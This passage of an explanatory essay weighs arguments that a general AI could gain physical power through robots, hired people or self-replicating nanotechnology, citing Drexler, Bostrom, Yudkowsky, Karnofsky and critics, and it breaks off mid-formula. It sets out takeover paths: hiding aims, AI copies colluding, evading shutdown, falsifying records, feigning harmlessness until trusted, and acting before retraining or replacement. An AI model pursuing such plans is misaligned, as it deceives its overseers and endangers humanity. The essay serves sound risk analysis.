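# How a general AI with access to robotics or nanotechnology could physically threaten humanity

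## The claim and the steps it depends on

A general AI is software that can do most of the intellectual work a skilled human can do, across fields. It can cause physical harm only through the people or machines that act on its output. Since the 1980s, some engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a system able to design and build robots or molecule-sized machines could use them to act physically and endanger humanity as a whole. Sceptics think this would be much harder than it looks, because factories depend on thousands of suppliers and people resist what threatens them.

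Stated carefully, the claim is that a general AI with physical access could cause harm on the scale of humanity if it also had a goal that led to such harm or followed someone's instructions to cause it. Physical access means the ability to direct actuators. An actuator is anything that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, a robot arm, a laboratory instrument, or a person who acts on an emailed request. An AI has physical access whether the owners granted it or the AI bought it, persuaded someone to provide it, or took it without permission.

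The "if" separates capability, what would happen if the system tried, from motive, whether it would try. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) kept the two apart in *Existential Risks* when he imagined people mistakenly giving harmful goals to a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He wrote that such a machine might annihilate humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". In this example, the mistake supplies the motive, and Bostrom assumes the power without arguing for it at that point. A human can also supply the motive by ordering a perfectly obedient system to do harm. Evidence about robots or chemistry bears only on capability and cannot show that an AI would have a harmful goal.

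### Five steps from a signal to a large effect

An AI that turns information into large-scale physical harm has to get through five steps:

- Access: some actuator responds to the AI's signals.
- Design: the AI works out what to build, in enough detail for a builder to follow.
- Fabrication: a person or a machine makes a first copy that works.
- Scaling: one copy becomes enough copies to matter.
- Use: the copies reach the place where they have their effect.

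A harmless example shows how the steps differ. A farm-equipment firm gives an AI an email account, a drawing program and a purchasing card with a spending limit, and asks it for a small irrigation pump. The AI sizes the impeller, picks a stock motor and simulates the flow. It sends drawings to a machine shop, where a technician assembles the first pump and finds that it leaks at the shaft seal because the real shaft is rougher than the simulated one. The technician sends a photograph, the AI changes the seal groove, and the second pump doesn't leak. To make a thousand pumps, the firm hires a workshop, which has to buy a thousand motors and spend some weeks on the job. Trucks then carry the pumps to farms, where farmers have to install them before they can irrigate anything.

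The AI did the design, and people did nearly all the rest. Any of them could have refused, but nobody had a reason to. A harmful project loses that cooperation as soon as its suppliers understand its purpose, so it has to conceal that purpose, do without people, or get far enough that refusal comes too late to stop it.

In the scaling step, production can grow linearly or exponentially. If one pump takes an hour of bench time, a thousand pumps take a thousand hours. A self-replicating system is a machine or a set of factories that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials, so its numbers double in a fixed period, called the doubling time. Ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024, and thirty-three turn it into about 8.6 billion, more than one for every person alive. Much of the argument about physical danger is therefore about replication. A robot that assembles robots from delivered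 parts does not meet this definition, and its numbers grow only as fast as the parts arrive.

Sceptics can also point out that if each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed only about 33% of the time. At 50% per step, the figure falls to about 3%. Proponents answer that this describes one plan tried once. A capable system could pursue several plans together, and the skill it uses in design probably helps it obtain access as well. They are right that the steps are dependent, which people who multiply rough guesses tend to forget. Their argument is weaker on repeated attempts, because a failed attempt may alert the people who can prevent the next one.

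### People, robots and molecules

Getting people to follow its instructions is the most complete way for an AI to act physically today. Drivers and warehouse workers already take their tasks from software, and contract manufacturers accept drawings from clients they have never met. An AI that can write persuasively and pay an invoice can, in principle, hire anyone who sells labour. To threaten humanity as a whole, it would need those people to keep cooperating with a project directed against them, out of ignorance or fear, or because other humans in charge want it done. An AI that needs people to run its power stations and replace its hardware also cannot kill everyone and keep operating.

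Robots and automated factories could in theory remove that dependence. Industrial robots weld, paint and move goods in places people have arranged for them, but people still install and repair them and do much of the irregular work. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a Fujitsu Fanuc plant whose machining section had nineteen workers on the floor by day and none at night. The plant made 250 machines a month, including 100 robots. He reasoned that robots could eventually make the parts, run the mines and generators, and assemble more robots, so that a network of factories spread across a landscape would together form one very large replicator.

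He also identified computer chips as the hard part, because the equipment for making them is too bulky to fit inside a small replicator. A replicator that got its chips from outside would be simpler to build, and its need for them would help keep it, in his phrase, "on a firm leash". For the robotic route to fully support the claim, automation would have to extend through the whole supply chain, including the parts that are now hardest to automate. Partial automation could still matter a great deal to a human army or a government that supplied the rest.

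The third route is molecular. DNA synthesizers are actuators at this scale because they take a digital sequence and produce the physical molecule, which the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2025) calls "transforming bits into atoms". Protein design has also advanced. Drexler wrote in 1986 that the best programs of the day could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), anyone with a computer can now use AI to estimate a protein's shape, though proteins that sit in membranes or change shape remain difficult. The same review adds that these tools depended on decades of laborious laboratory work. The success in design therefore required a large stock of existing physical measurements.

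This route includes engineered biology, which is already an industry, and molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built. The proposed nanotechnology consists of machines built with every atom in a planned place, which could build more machines of the same kind. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from examples in living things. Algae are solar-powered, micron-wide factories that copy themselves in less than a day, and ribosomes, the protein-making machinery of cells, assemble whatever proteins their instructions specify. These examples prove that self-replicating molecular machinery can exist. They are weaker evidence for a general builder of arbitrary machines, because ribosomes string together amino acids and make other materials, such as bone, only indirectly. Yudkowsky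 and Soares predict that a sufficiently intelligent designer would engineer machines that go well beyond biology.

The wider argument does not depend on nanotechnology. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that deep learning has opened a path to molecular machinery through protein engineering, but he himself tells readers to take this as "an important heads-up, not a key argument". He thinks other physical capabilities that AI makes possible have large enough consequences for most purposes.

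### Three outcomes that people confuse

"Threaten humanity" can mean at least three things. Extinction means that every human dies. Catastrophe means that a very large share of humanity dies. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future.

How difficult each of the five steps is depends on the outcome. The use step is hardest for extinction, since the harm has to reach the last isolated groups as well as the cities. A catastrophe requires widespread harm, but the harm doesn't have to reach everyone. Disempowerment might involve few deaths, but it has to last, so whoever or whatever holds control must keep its machines supplied and put down every later attempt to take control back. A sceptic who argues that no machine could find every survivor on every remote island may be right about extinction, but this would not rule out disempowerment. Similarly,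 showing that AI could displace human governments does not show that anyone would die.

Bostrom's vocabulary, which much of the later literature adopted, groups these outcomes differently. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition covers extinction and most versions of disempowerment, but not a catastrophe from which humanity recovers, which he classed as "endurable", however horrible. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among the sudden extinction risks, so he plainly meant to include a superintelligence that killed every human and survived. Read literally, though, the first clause would not apply to that case if a machine can count as life, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Two authors who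 both write "existential" may mean different events.

### From von Neumann to *Engines of Creation*

In September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea of self-reproducing machines a logical basis in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, where he took up an apparent paradox. Organisms reproduce, yet a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product plus the equipment to carry the description out, which should make it more complicated than what it builds. A machine that copied itself would also seem to need a description that contained itself, without end.

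Von Neumann's solution uses one set of instructions in two ways. Automaton A builds whatever an instruction describes, and automaton B copies any instruction without interpreting it. A controller, C, has A build the new machine, has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. A, B and C together form D, and the instruction I<sub>D</sub> describes D. The combination E = D + I<sub>D</sub> can then reproduce itself. This avoids an infinite regress of descriptions because I<sub>D</sub> describes only D, and B copies I<sub>D</sub> for the offspring. Von Neumann remarked that the instruction functions roughly as a gene does.

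Von Neumann showed that scaling by self-copying involves no logical contradiction, but he left open whether a machine could physically do it. He assumed away much of the fabrication step by placing his automaton in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of ready-made part float in large numbers. The history *From Idea to Reality* points out that the design also made no provision for fuel, energy or self-maintenance.

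In *Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1959) proposed remote-controlled mechanical hands at a quarter of normal scale, which would build hands at a quarter of their own scale, and so on. If every set made ten copies at each stage, six stages would give a million sets at about 1/4,000 of full size. A billion lathes at that scale would use less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman warned that each stage would need fresh work to restore precision and that molecular attraction would make tiny parts stick together. As far as he could see, the laws of physics did not forbid arranging things atom by atom. The physicist Donald Eigler writes in *Feynman’s Vision* that the lecture did not really become famous until the 1990s.

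*Engines of Creation* combined replication with small size. Drexler's answer to the need for a reservoir of ready-made parts was that molecular machines would build with atoms, which don't have to be manufactured. He imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that adds a million atoms a second and so copies itself in a thousand seconds. Working alone for ten hours, it would make 36 copies. If every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion. At that rate the replicators would outweigh the Earth within two days, though Drexler noted that the bottle of chemicals supplying them would run dry long before then. His later technical work tried to give the machines a firmer basis in physics.

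The same book tied nanotechnology to AI. Drexler's example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that evolved fleets for a naval war game in overnight simulations. Lenat used the result to win the 1981 national tournament, and credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. Drexler expected EURISKO's successors to design molecular machines before the tools to build them existed. The designs would accumulate, and a great deal of hardware could follow very suddenly once the tools arrived.

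He warned of runaway replicators, the "gray goo" problem, and of AI systems that might displace people "depending on their natures and their goals". He was at least as worried about states, arguing that a government with replicators and advanced AI would no longer need its people as workers and could discard them. The argument therefore depended on motive from the start, and a government could supply that motive.

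A general theory of such risks followed in the 2000s. Bostrom's 2002 paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, as Bostrom explained in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He roughly ranked sudden extinction risks by probability, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In the nanotechnology entry, a malicious human releases the replicators. The superintelligence develops and uses the nanotechnology itself only in later scenarios by Yudkowsky and by Bostrom.

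### What each kind of evidence can settle

A calculation can show that physics permits something, but not when or how it will be achieved. Feynman calculated that every book ever written would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, at about a hundred atoms per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a triumph of foresight, but they also report that a two-terabyte memory card, which is larger than Feynman's cube, holds about 1/57 as much. Both points are fair. Miniaturisation went a very long way in the direction he indicated, but it took more than sixty years, and chipmakers did it without the chain of ever smaller mechanical hands he had suggested. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed.

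Experiments show what a system can do now under test conditions, but a success may depend heavily on the people who prepared the bench and cleaned up between trials. Evidence of failure also goes out of date, as Drexler's remark about protein folding did. Observed cases prove that something can happen outside a laboratory, but a handful of them gives little indication of how often it will.

Production data show the speed of production only for the economy they come from. Fanuc's robots were helping to make robots in the early 1980s, but runaway growth did not follow because people and outside suppliers provided everything else. This history is evidence against the idea that robots making robots would be enough on its own to cause runaway growth. It does not show how fast a fully automated production chain would grow. Nobody has had one to measure, so economic models have to rely on assumptions.

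Scenario studies test whether anyone can describe a complete path through the five steps. If careful people fail to find one, that is some evidence that the path is hard, but a superintelligence would by definition be better at finding one. Surveys record opinion, so they can show whether a worry is limited to a few people or widespread among those who know the field. The answers depend heavily on which of the three outcomes respondents are asked about.

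## Theoretical arguments that intelligence can become physical power

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the case that one could overpower humanity rests mostly on theory. The best-known arguments make different assumptions. Yudkowsky assumes one very capable system and a technology that does not exist yet. Bostrom assumes a system that is much better than the rest of the world at inventing technology, whatever that technology turns out to be. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes AIs that are no smarter than people but extremely numerous.

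### An AI with only an internet connection

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He published his version in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He returned to it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In steps, the argument runs:

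1. An AI can become much better than humans at science and engineering, and can think much faster.
2. It has some channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection.
3. Through that channel it can get commercial laboratories and at least one unsuspecting person to make a first, crude set of molecular tools.
4. Those tools can build better ones, and eventually self-replicating machinery that does not depend on human industry.
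5. Whoever controls such machinery can act on the whole world faster than people can respond.

If all of this holds, an internet connection is enough for an AI to overpower humanity.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, as evidence that human ability is not a ceiling. AlphaZero supports that point, but the rules of Go can be programmed exactly, so it could play an enormous number of games at almost no cost and learn from every result. Chemistry cannot be simulated so perfectly. Yudkowsky acknowledges the problem elsewhere on the same list, writing that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much. The AI would have to apply skills it had learned on cheaper problems. The argument requires that transfer to work very well, and AlphaZero is not evidence that it would, because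 it trained only on the games it went on to play.

The claims about access and outside help seem much better supported. Companies routinely connect AI systems to the internet, laboratories make molecules to order for customers they have never met, and people fall for crude frauds every day.

Most of the disagreement is about the step from crude tools to self-replicating ones. Yudkowsky calls his scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and probably better. He supports this with existing analyses of what nanotechnology could physically achieve. Those analyses concern how finished machines would perform, and whether they are right about that is a question for physics. They don't show how to get from a beaker of made-to-order proteins to a finished machine, so they don't establish a lower bound on anyone's ability to build one.

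The 2008 chapter also gave a rough timetable of about a week for an AI to go from predicting how proteins fold to having molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky presented this as something he could imagine, and added that a smarter mind would probably find a better way. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that week as about 19,000 years, but molecules would still react and couriers would still drive at their usual speeds. The AI's goal would be what Yudkowsky calls "rapid infrastructure", a way of acting on the physical world on its own timescale. The difficulty is in the period before it has this, when it still depends on couriers.

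If an AI controlled machinery that copied itself from common materials, it is hard to see what could stop it except rival machinery of similar quality. Killing everyone would still be harder than defeating humanity. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky noted a large gap between "almost extinct" and extinct, and in the 2022 version the machines spread through the whole atmosphere before they act.

### Takeover through superior technology

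Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) does not tie the danger to a particular invention. Its argument about takeover comes down to something like this:

1. An AI that improves itself can come to exceed the rest of civilisation combined at planning, persuasion, hacking or inventing technology.
2. It can hide its aims while people are still able to stop it.
3. Its lead in ability turns into a lead in working equipment.
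4. It has no rival of similar ability, and people have not arranged effective safeguards in advance.

Such a system could then take control, by means that nobody can list beforehand.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. An AI that was better than everyone else combined at strategy and weapons research would presumably win a conflict with them, but this is nearly true by definition. The argument therefore depends on the open question of whether any system would reach that level, and in particular whether one without its own laboratories could be better than all the world's laboratories at inventing technology.

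*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's map of the book's central argument, gives two reasons to think superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. There are several technical routes to it, and intelligent systems can help improve intelligent systems. These are reasons to expect a more intelligent system, but they don't address whether a system that is ahead in ability would also get ahead in equipment.

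The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a runaway lead in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He used the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist whose team built tools to help itself build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. If tools that improve tools could give a small group a decisive lead, his team should have had one, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have changed much, because useful tools require thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

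Yudkowsky answered that a competitor's advantage depends on how quickly its output improves its own ability. Engelbart's tools made his team's work easier but left their brains as they were, whereas an AI could improve the system that does its thinking. That difference is real, and Engelbart is only one case, so Yudkowsky probably has the better argument for software. Hanson's point about small insights is stronger for hardware, where people usually learn through trial and error that a seal leaks or a solvent damages the casing.

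*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) combines the argument about power with one about motive. Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies train AI systems rather than write them line by line, so nobody can inspect a system to learn what it will do. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, that these goals will probably differ from the ones its makers intended, and that a superintelligence with such goals would see little use in keeping people around. They also argue that people would lose the resulting conflict. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists their reasons for expecting this: computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, software can copy itself in minutes, and a superintelligence could find strategies that no human can anticipate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825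 facing a modern army.

The comparison between an AI and a modern military assumes that the AI already has the military's equipment. A modern military has two centuries more knowledge than one from 1825, but it also has the refineries, factories and mechanics that those centuries produced. An officer who travelled back to 1825 with a complete library of modern engineering would not win any battles with it that year. An AI would start in a much better position because the factories already exist and many of them accept orders from customers they don't know. It would still have to use its knowledge to get equipment while its opponents were able to interfere.

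Kraus also questions whether a superintelligence would have no rivals, since billions of other competent AI agents could be running by the time it arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might collude. That dispute is about the agents' motives, so facts about robots will not settle it. Kraus adds that people could make several steps harder without understanding superintelligence. Companies could guard their models against theft, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI models could scan an advanced system's outputs and messages for signs of malice.

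### Many copies and no exotic technology

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's case and then argues that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has more steps than the others, but most of them are less strange:

1. Developers build an AI that can do nearly anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
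2. Running the AI takes so much less computation than training it that developers can run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies earn money, rent more computers and multiply.
4. They cooperate with one another against people.
5. They secure places where people cannot switch them off.
6. From there they gather enough robots, weapons and human allies to overpower everyone else.

To estimate the number of copies, Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, figures he adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time, or a little over 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equivalent to about 6% of the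 world's working-age population.

The result depends entirely on the ratio between the two assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times more computation, there would be about three million copies. Three million tireless engineers would still outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, so the argument holds even if the estimate is quite far off. The argument is weaker on physical action, because the copies are remote workers and adding more of them doesn't itself provide manual labor. Karnofsky expects them to recruit people, operate robots and drones that humans have already handed over to AI, and set up factories with the money they earn.

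Karnofsky takes little comfort from people's ability to cut the power, because human allies could rent property and servers for the AIs in their own names, or the AIs could make a company's records show ordinary work while its machines did something else. Both tricks seem possible, since human criminals manage versions of them. But the AIs would have to keep up the deception while they grew from a few rented servers into a military power, and growth on that scale leaves traces in electricity bills, land purchases and parts orders.

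The weakest step in the argument is that AIs would cooperate with each other. Karnofsky assumes this, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the need for AIs at different companies to coordinate. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if nearly all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

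This argument relies less on future technology than the other two. It also fits disempowerment better than extinction, because its AIs use landlords, technicians and political allies throughout.

### The maintenance problem

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run its power stations and make its chips would soon stop working, and it would fail at any goal that required it to keep running. Chip plants in turn rely on skilled staff and a long chain of suppliers.

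*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay that disagrees with Yudkowsky, argues that there are probably far easier ways than nanotechnology to kill all or nearly all humans, but that most of them would leave the AI with no source of new chips or power. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore needs nanotechnology to replace human workers at least as much as it needs a weapon, and *AGI Ruin* accordingly describes capabilities "independent of human infrastructure".

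If molecular machines were impossible or slow to develop, robots would have to do the work all along the supply chain. This makes robotics central to any account in which an AI kills everyone and keeps operating. How fast robots could take over the work is partly an empirical question about production rates.

The AI would not need to replace all human workers at once, because some of their work is more urgent than the rest. If its servers and spare parts would last five years, it would have that long to learn to make chips without people, but only hours or days to take over the electricity supply. An AI with a few private power plants, a large stock of parts and enough robots to expand from there might survive, while one that depended on the public grid would not. Proponents therefore only have to show that a robot-run base much smaller than modern industry could keep itself going and grow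 before the stocks ran out.

The maintenance problem also does not protect against every kind of AI. A system with no stake in its own future, or one that follows the orders of a person with no such stake, could cause a disaster that also shut it down. *Making Nanobots* acknowledges that an AI could do this by accident too. The problem mostly disappears in cases of disempowerment, because people keep working and lose only control.

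The obvious strategy for an AI that does need to continue is to wait. Karnofsky's 2022 essay compares hostile AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning. In the 2025 interview he went further, saying that in many ways the best strategy would be to "do absolutely nothing". People would come to trust a helpful, honest and harmless AI and put it in charge of more and more, and they would build the robots and improve the AI themselves.

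*Making Nanobots* also starts from an AI's dependence on people but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that as long as an AI cannot replace humans, researchers can study it, correct it and build a better one, even if its ultimate goals are wrong. Karnofsky worries that a patient AI would give them little to study because it would show no bad behaviour. Both can be right, since researchers would gain time even if the absence of bad behaviour were little evidence that the AI is safe. How useful that time is depends on whether they find ways to examine an AI's goals before it acts on them.

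Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because its developers might retrain it or replace it with a newer model, or a rival AI with different goals might act first. An AI that expected to lose its position within a year might reasonably act now on a plan with poor odds. The maintenance problem is therefore a weaker reason to expect delay from such an AI than from one that expects to keep its position.

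### How much experiment a new machine needs

The dispute over Yudkowsky's scenario is largely about whether the AI would need trial and error. *Making Nanobots* takes no position on whether self-replicating nanobots are possible and allows that the AI could be much more intelligent than people, but it denies that such an AI could go straight from a design to a working machine. Nobody has data on how these new molecular parts would behave together, so somebody has to make them, watch them fail and report exactly how they failed. That takes first-rate laboratories, which people run. According to the paper, those people could probably delay this step by years if they wanted to and had modest cooperation from the rest of the world.

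The essay considers several ways around this. Engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it, and no catalogue of tested parts exists for nanomachines. Living cells are already self-copying molecular machines, but making them run software and communicate with the AI would itself be a large research project. The AI might hide its experiments inside harmless work, but it would learn little about nanomachines from unrelated experiments. It might instead simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws very well. But according to the essay, nobody can apply those laws exactly to a large molecular system, and scientists trust their approximations because experiments have confirmed them.

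This last answer is the weakest. A commenter on the essay pointed out that density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave in molecules, gives fairly accurate results in a small fraction of the computing time a full calculation needs. A designer also needs the detailed physics only for the basic parts. Chip engineers simulate the flow of charge in a transistor, then treat the transistor as a component with known behaviour when they design the circuit. An AI could do the same with molecules if its model of the basic parts was right.

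Another commenter quoted Drexler's observation in *Radical Abundance* that nobody calculates the tensile strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up, or pull a sample until it breaks, and then add a safety margin to cover what they don't know. The passage supports both sides, because it shows that people can build reliable things with incomplete knowledge, but also that someone had to test the steel first.

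Yudkowsky replied to the essay that in 2008 people had told him even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. He himself had thought it the hardest step of the pathway, and had claimed only that an AI could do it for proteins chosen to be easy to predict. AlphaFold 2, a program far short of general intelligence, then predicted the structures of natural proteins in general. The sceptics had been badly wrong, and he thought the essay's style of reasoning would have led its author to the same mistake.

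This is a useful warning against declaring a problem unsolvable, but it is less useful as an answer to the objection, because AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements and nobody has comparable data for new kinds of molecular machines. The essay's author adds that knowing a molecule's shape is not the same as knowing what it does.

The disagreement is partly about how much can be learned from existing data. *AGI Ruin* points out that each bit of information a mind could not already predict can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they were. At that rate, twenty yes-or-no results would single out one design from a million equally likely ones. But a result rules something out only if the rival possibilities predicted different results. If two theories of how a molecular part behaves predict the same result for every measurement anyone has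 made, no amount of thought about those measurements can show which theory is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay, makes a similar point about particle accelerators, which physicists need because ordinary observations provide no useful information about very high energies. Proponents suspect that the existing scientific record contains far more relevant information than people have extracted from it, which may well be true for some molecules but not others.

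Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some experiment is necessary. Kraus quotes their reply that a superintelligence would use advanced simulations, extract everything it could from existing observations, "overengineer its technology" to cope with remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. A simple formula shows what each of these could achieve:

*T* = *W*/*s* + *r* × *d*

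Here *T* is the total time, *W* is the thinking time at human speed, *s* is how many times faster the AI thinks, *r* is the number of rounds of experiments that must happen one after another, and *d* is the length of each round. Suppose a project needs eight years of thought and 200 two-week rounds of experiments. Thinking a million times faster cuts the eight years to about four minutes, but the experiments still take more than seven and a half years. If faster laboratories shorten each round to three days, the experiments take 20 months. If better-chosen experiments also reduce the 200 rounds to 20, the whole project takes two months.

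These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why thinking faster achieves little by itself once experiments take up most of the schedule. The time saved then depends mainly on how far intelligence can reduce the number of rounds. Running experiments in parallel helps when the AI can plan them in advance, but not when it needs the result of one before it can design the next.

Over-engineering could make an AI's design much more likely to work. If a design has a thousand parts, the AI is 99% sure of each, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them work is about 1 in 23,000. If every part has an independent backup that is equally likely to work, the chance rises to about 90%. But the failures may not be independent. If the AI has misunderstood how the design's molecules stick to surfaces, a part and its backup will probably fail together. Redundancy protects much better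 against scattered errors than against a mistake in the underlying theory, which one would expect with a new kind of machinery.

Neither side has shown how many rounds of experiments a superintelligence would need. The sceptics base their estimate of years on experience with human researchers, who make more mistakes and read less than a superintelligence would. The proponents have no comparable experience behind their much shorter estimates. Kraus thinks the methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe could produce very large speed-ups, but that microscopic self-replicating factories might still be hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. In the comments on *Making Nanobots*, one of Yudkowsky's defenders said he would not willingly bet at even odds on whether an AI could build nanobots without earlier experiments, but that if forced to, he would bet that it could.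 The published arguments seem to support about that much confidence at most, and arguably less.

The objection may also weaken with time. The essay lists developments that could overturn it, including factories that can make new machines without major retooling, humanoid robots capable of laboratory work, and further human research on nanomachines. Each would either let the AI do physical work itself or leave it less to discover.

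### Pathways that nobody has described

Proponents often add that their argument doesn't depend on any particular method, because an AI that found one blocked would choose another. Bostrom wrote that one can draw conclusions about what an unopposed superintelligence would do "without knowing anything about the detailed means" it would adopt. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared people to wolves, which cannot understand how a gun works or what goes into making one.

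The logic of Karnofsky's argument is sound. It claims that at least one path exists, so refuting one path does not refute it. Proof that self-replicating nanobots are impossible would undermine Yudkowsky's example but not Karnofsky's argument. Even if each path is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one works can be much higher. If an AI had ten independent ways to gain decisive physical power, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 40%.

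But the paths are probably not independent. Nearly all of them require the AI to make something new work in the physical world, and any path that ends in human extinction requires it to replace the people who keep it running. An obstacle to meeting either requirement would block many paths at once, including ones nobody has described. Objections about experiments and maintenance are therefore more damaging than any objection to diamond-like bacteria or mail-order proteins.

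A common argument uses chess to show that an outcome can be predicted without knowing how it will come about. An amateur playing a strong chess program can be nearly sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. That confidence comes from a long record of similar games, played under fixed rules with equal starting pieces. There is no record of conflicts between superintelligences and civilisations, and the AI would start with far fewer resources than its opponent. The analogy supports the idea that a better planner can win in ways the weaker player doesn't foresee, but it doesn't show how far better planning can make up for having no factories.

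Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on examples. Their online notes to the book's sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, discuss technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop, and mention that the chapter itself answers the charge of "impossible sci-fi technology". Critics can attack these examples, but Yudkowsky and Soares can correctly reply that their claim never depended on them. This understandably frustrates critics, because a claim that survives the failure of every proposed example is hard to test, and its survival is weak evidence that it is true.

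Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also uses the idea more modestly, calling absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption". He argued that designers should check that an AI would be safe even if it could do anything, because a design that fails this check has a flaw. Engineers similarly test bridges against loads they will probably never carry. The assumption is sensible for designers, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would have such power.

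Researchers can test the broader claim by measuring something the paths have in common, the number of physical trials AI systems need to make new devices work. If more capable systems needed far fewer trials, that would support the claim even if nobody had identified the final technology. If the number hardly fell as systems improved, both known and unknown technologies would be less worrying.

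## Physical calculations about self-replicating nanotechnology

A superintelligence could only build what physics allows, however few trials it needed. Yudkowsky's scenario ends with microscopic machines that copy themselves without human industry. Since the 1980s, engineers and chemists have argued about whether such machines could exist, how fast they would multiply and what would stop them. Nobody has built one, so most of the evidence comes from calculations.

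### What living cells prove

Living cells prove that self-replicating molecular machinery can exist and show how fast it can work. Many strains of algae double in ten to twenty hours, and the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions a recently developed strain that takes just over two hours. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes when they have plenty of food.

All of these organisms work in water and build mainly with proteins, and nobody has shown that a replicator can do without either. Cells have not overrun the planet in billions of years. Algae, for example, run short of iron in parts of the open ocean, and other organisms eat them.

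Yudkowsky and Soares think the limits of cells are mostly limits of evolution. The forces that hold a protein in its folded shape are at best a tenth as strong as the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Such loosely held material suits evolution because a small mutation often produces something that still works. But evolution rarely produces a part that is useless until it is complete. Yudkowsky and Soares count only three freely rotating wheels in the history of life, all of them molecular. Engineers can build such parts because they don't need the intermediate stages to work, which is partly why aircraft carry far more than birds do.

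Some machines beat organisms at flying or lifting, which is a good reason to expect machines that outperform cells at particular jobs. It is a weaker reason to expect better replicators, because those machines are all built in factories and engineers have almost no record of competing with biology at self-replication.

### Building by position

Drexler made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically guiding reactive molecules into position. Molecules in a flask collide at random and react when their shapes and energies allow it. A mechanosynthesis tool would instead carry a few reactive atoms to a chosen site on the workpiece, bond them there, withdraw and reload. It would normally work in a vacuum so that nothing else could react with it.

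Heat makes this difficult because every atom at room temperature is shaking. A standard result in physics gives the typical sideways error of a tool tip:

*σ* = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*<sub>s</sub>)

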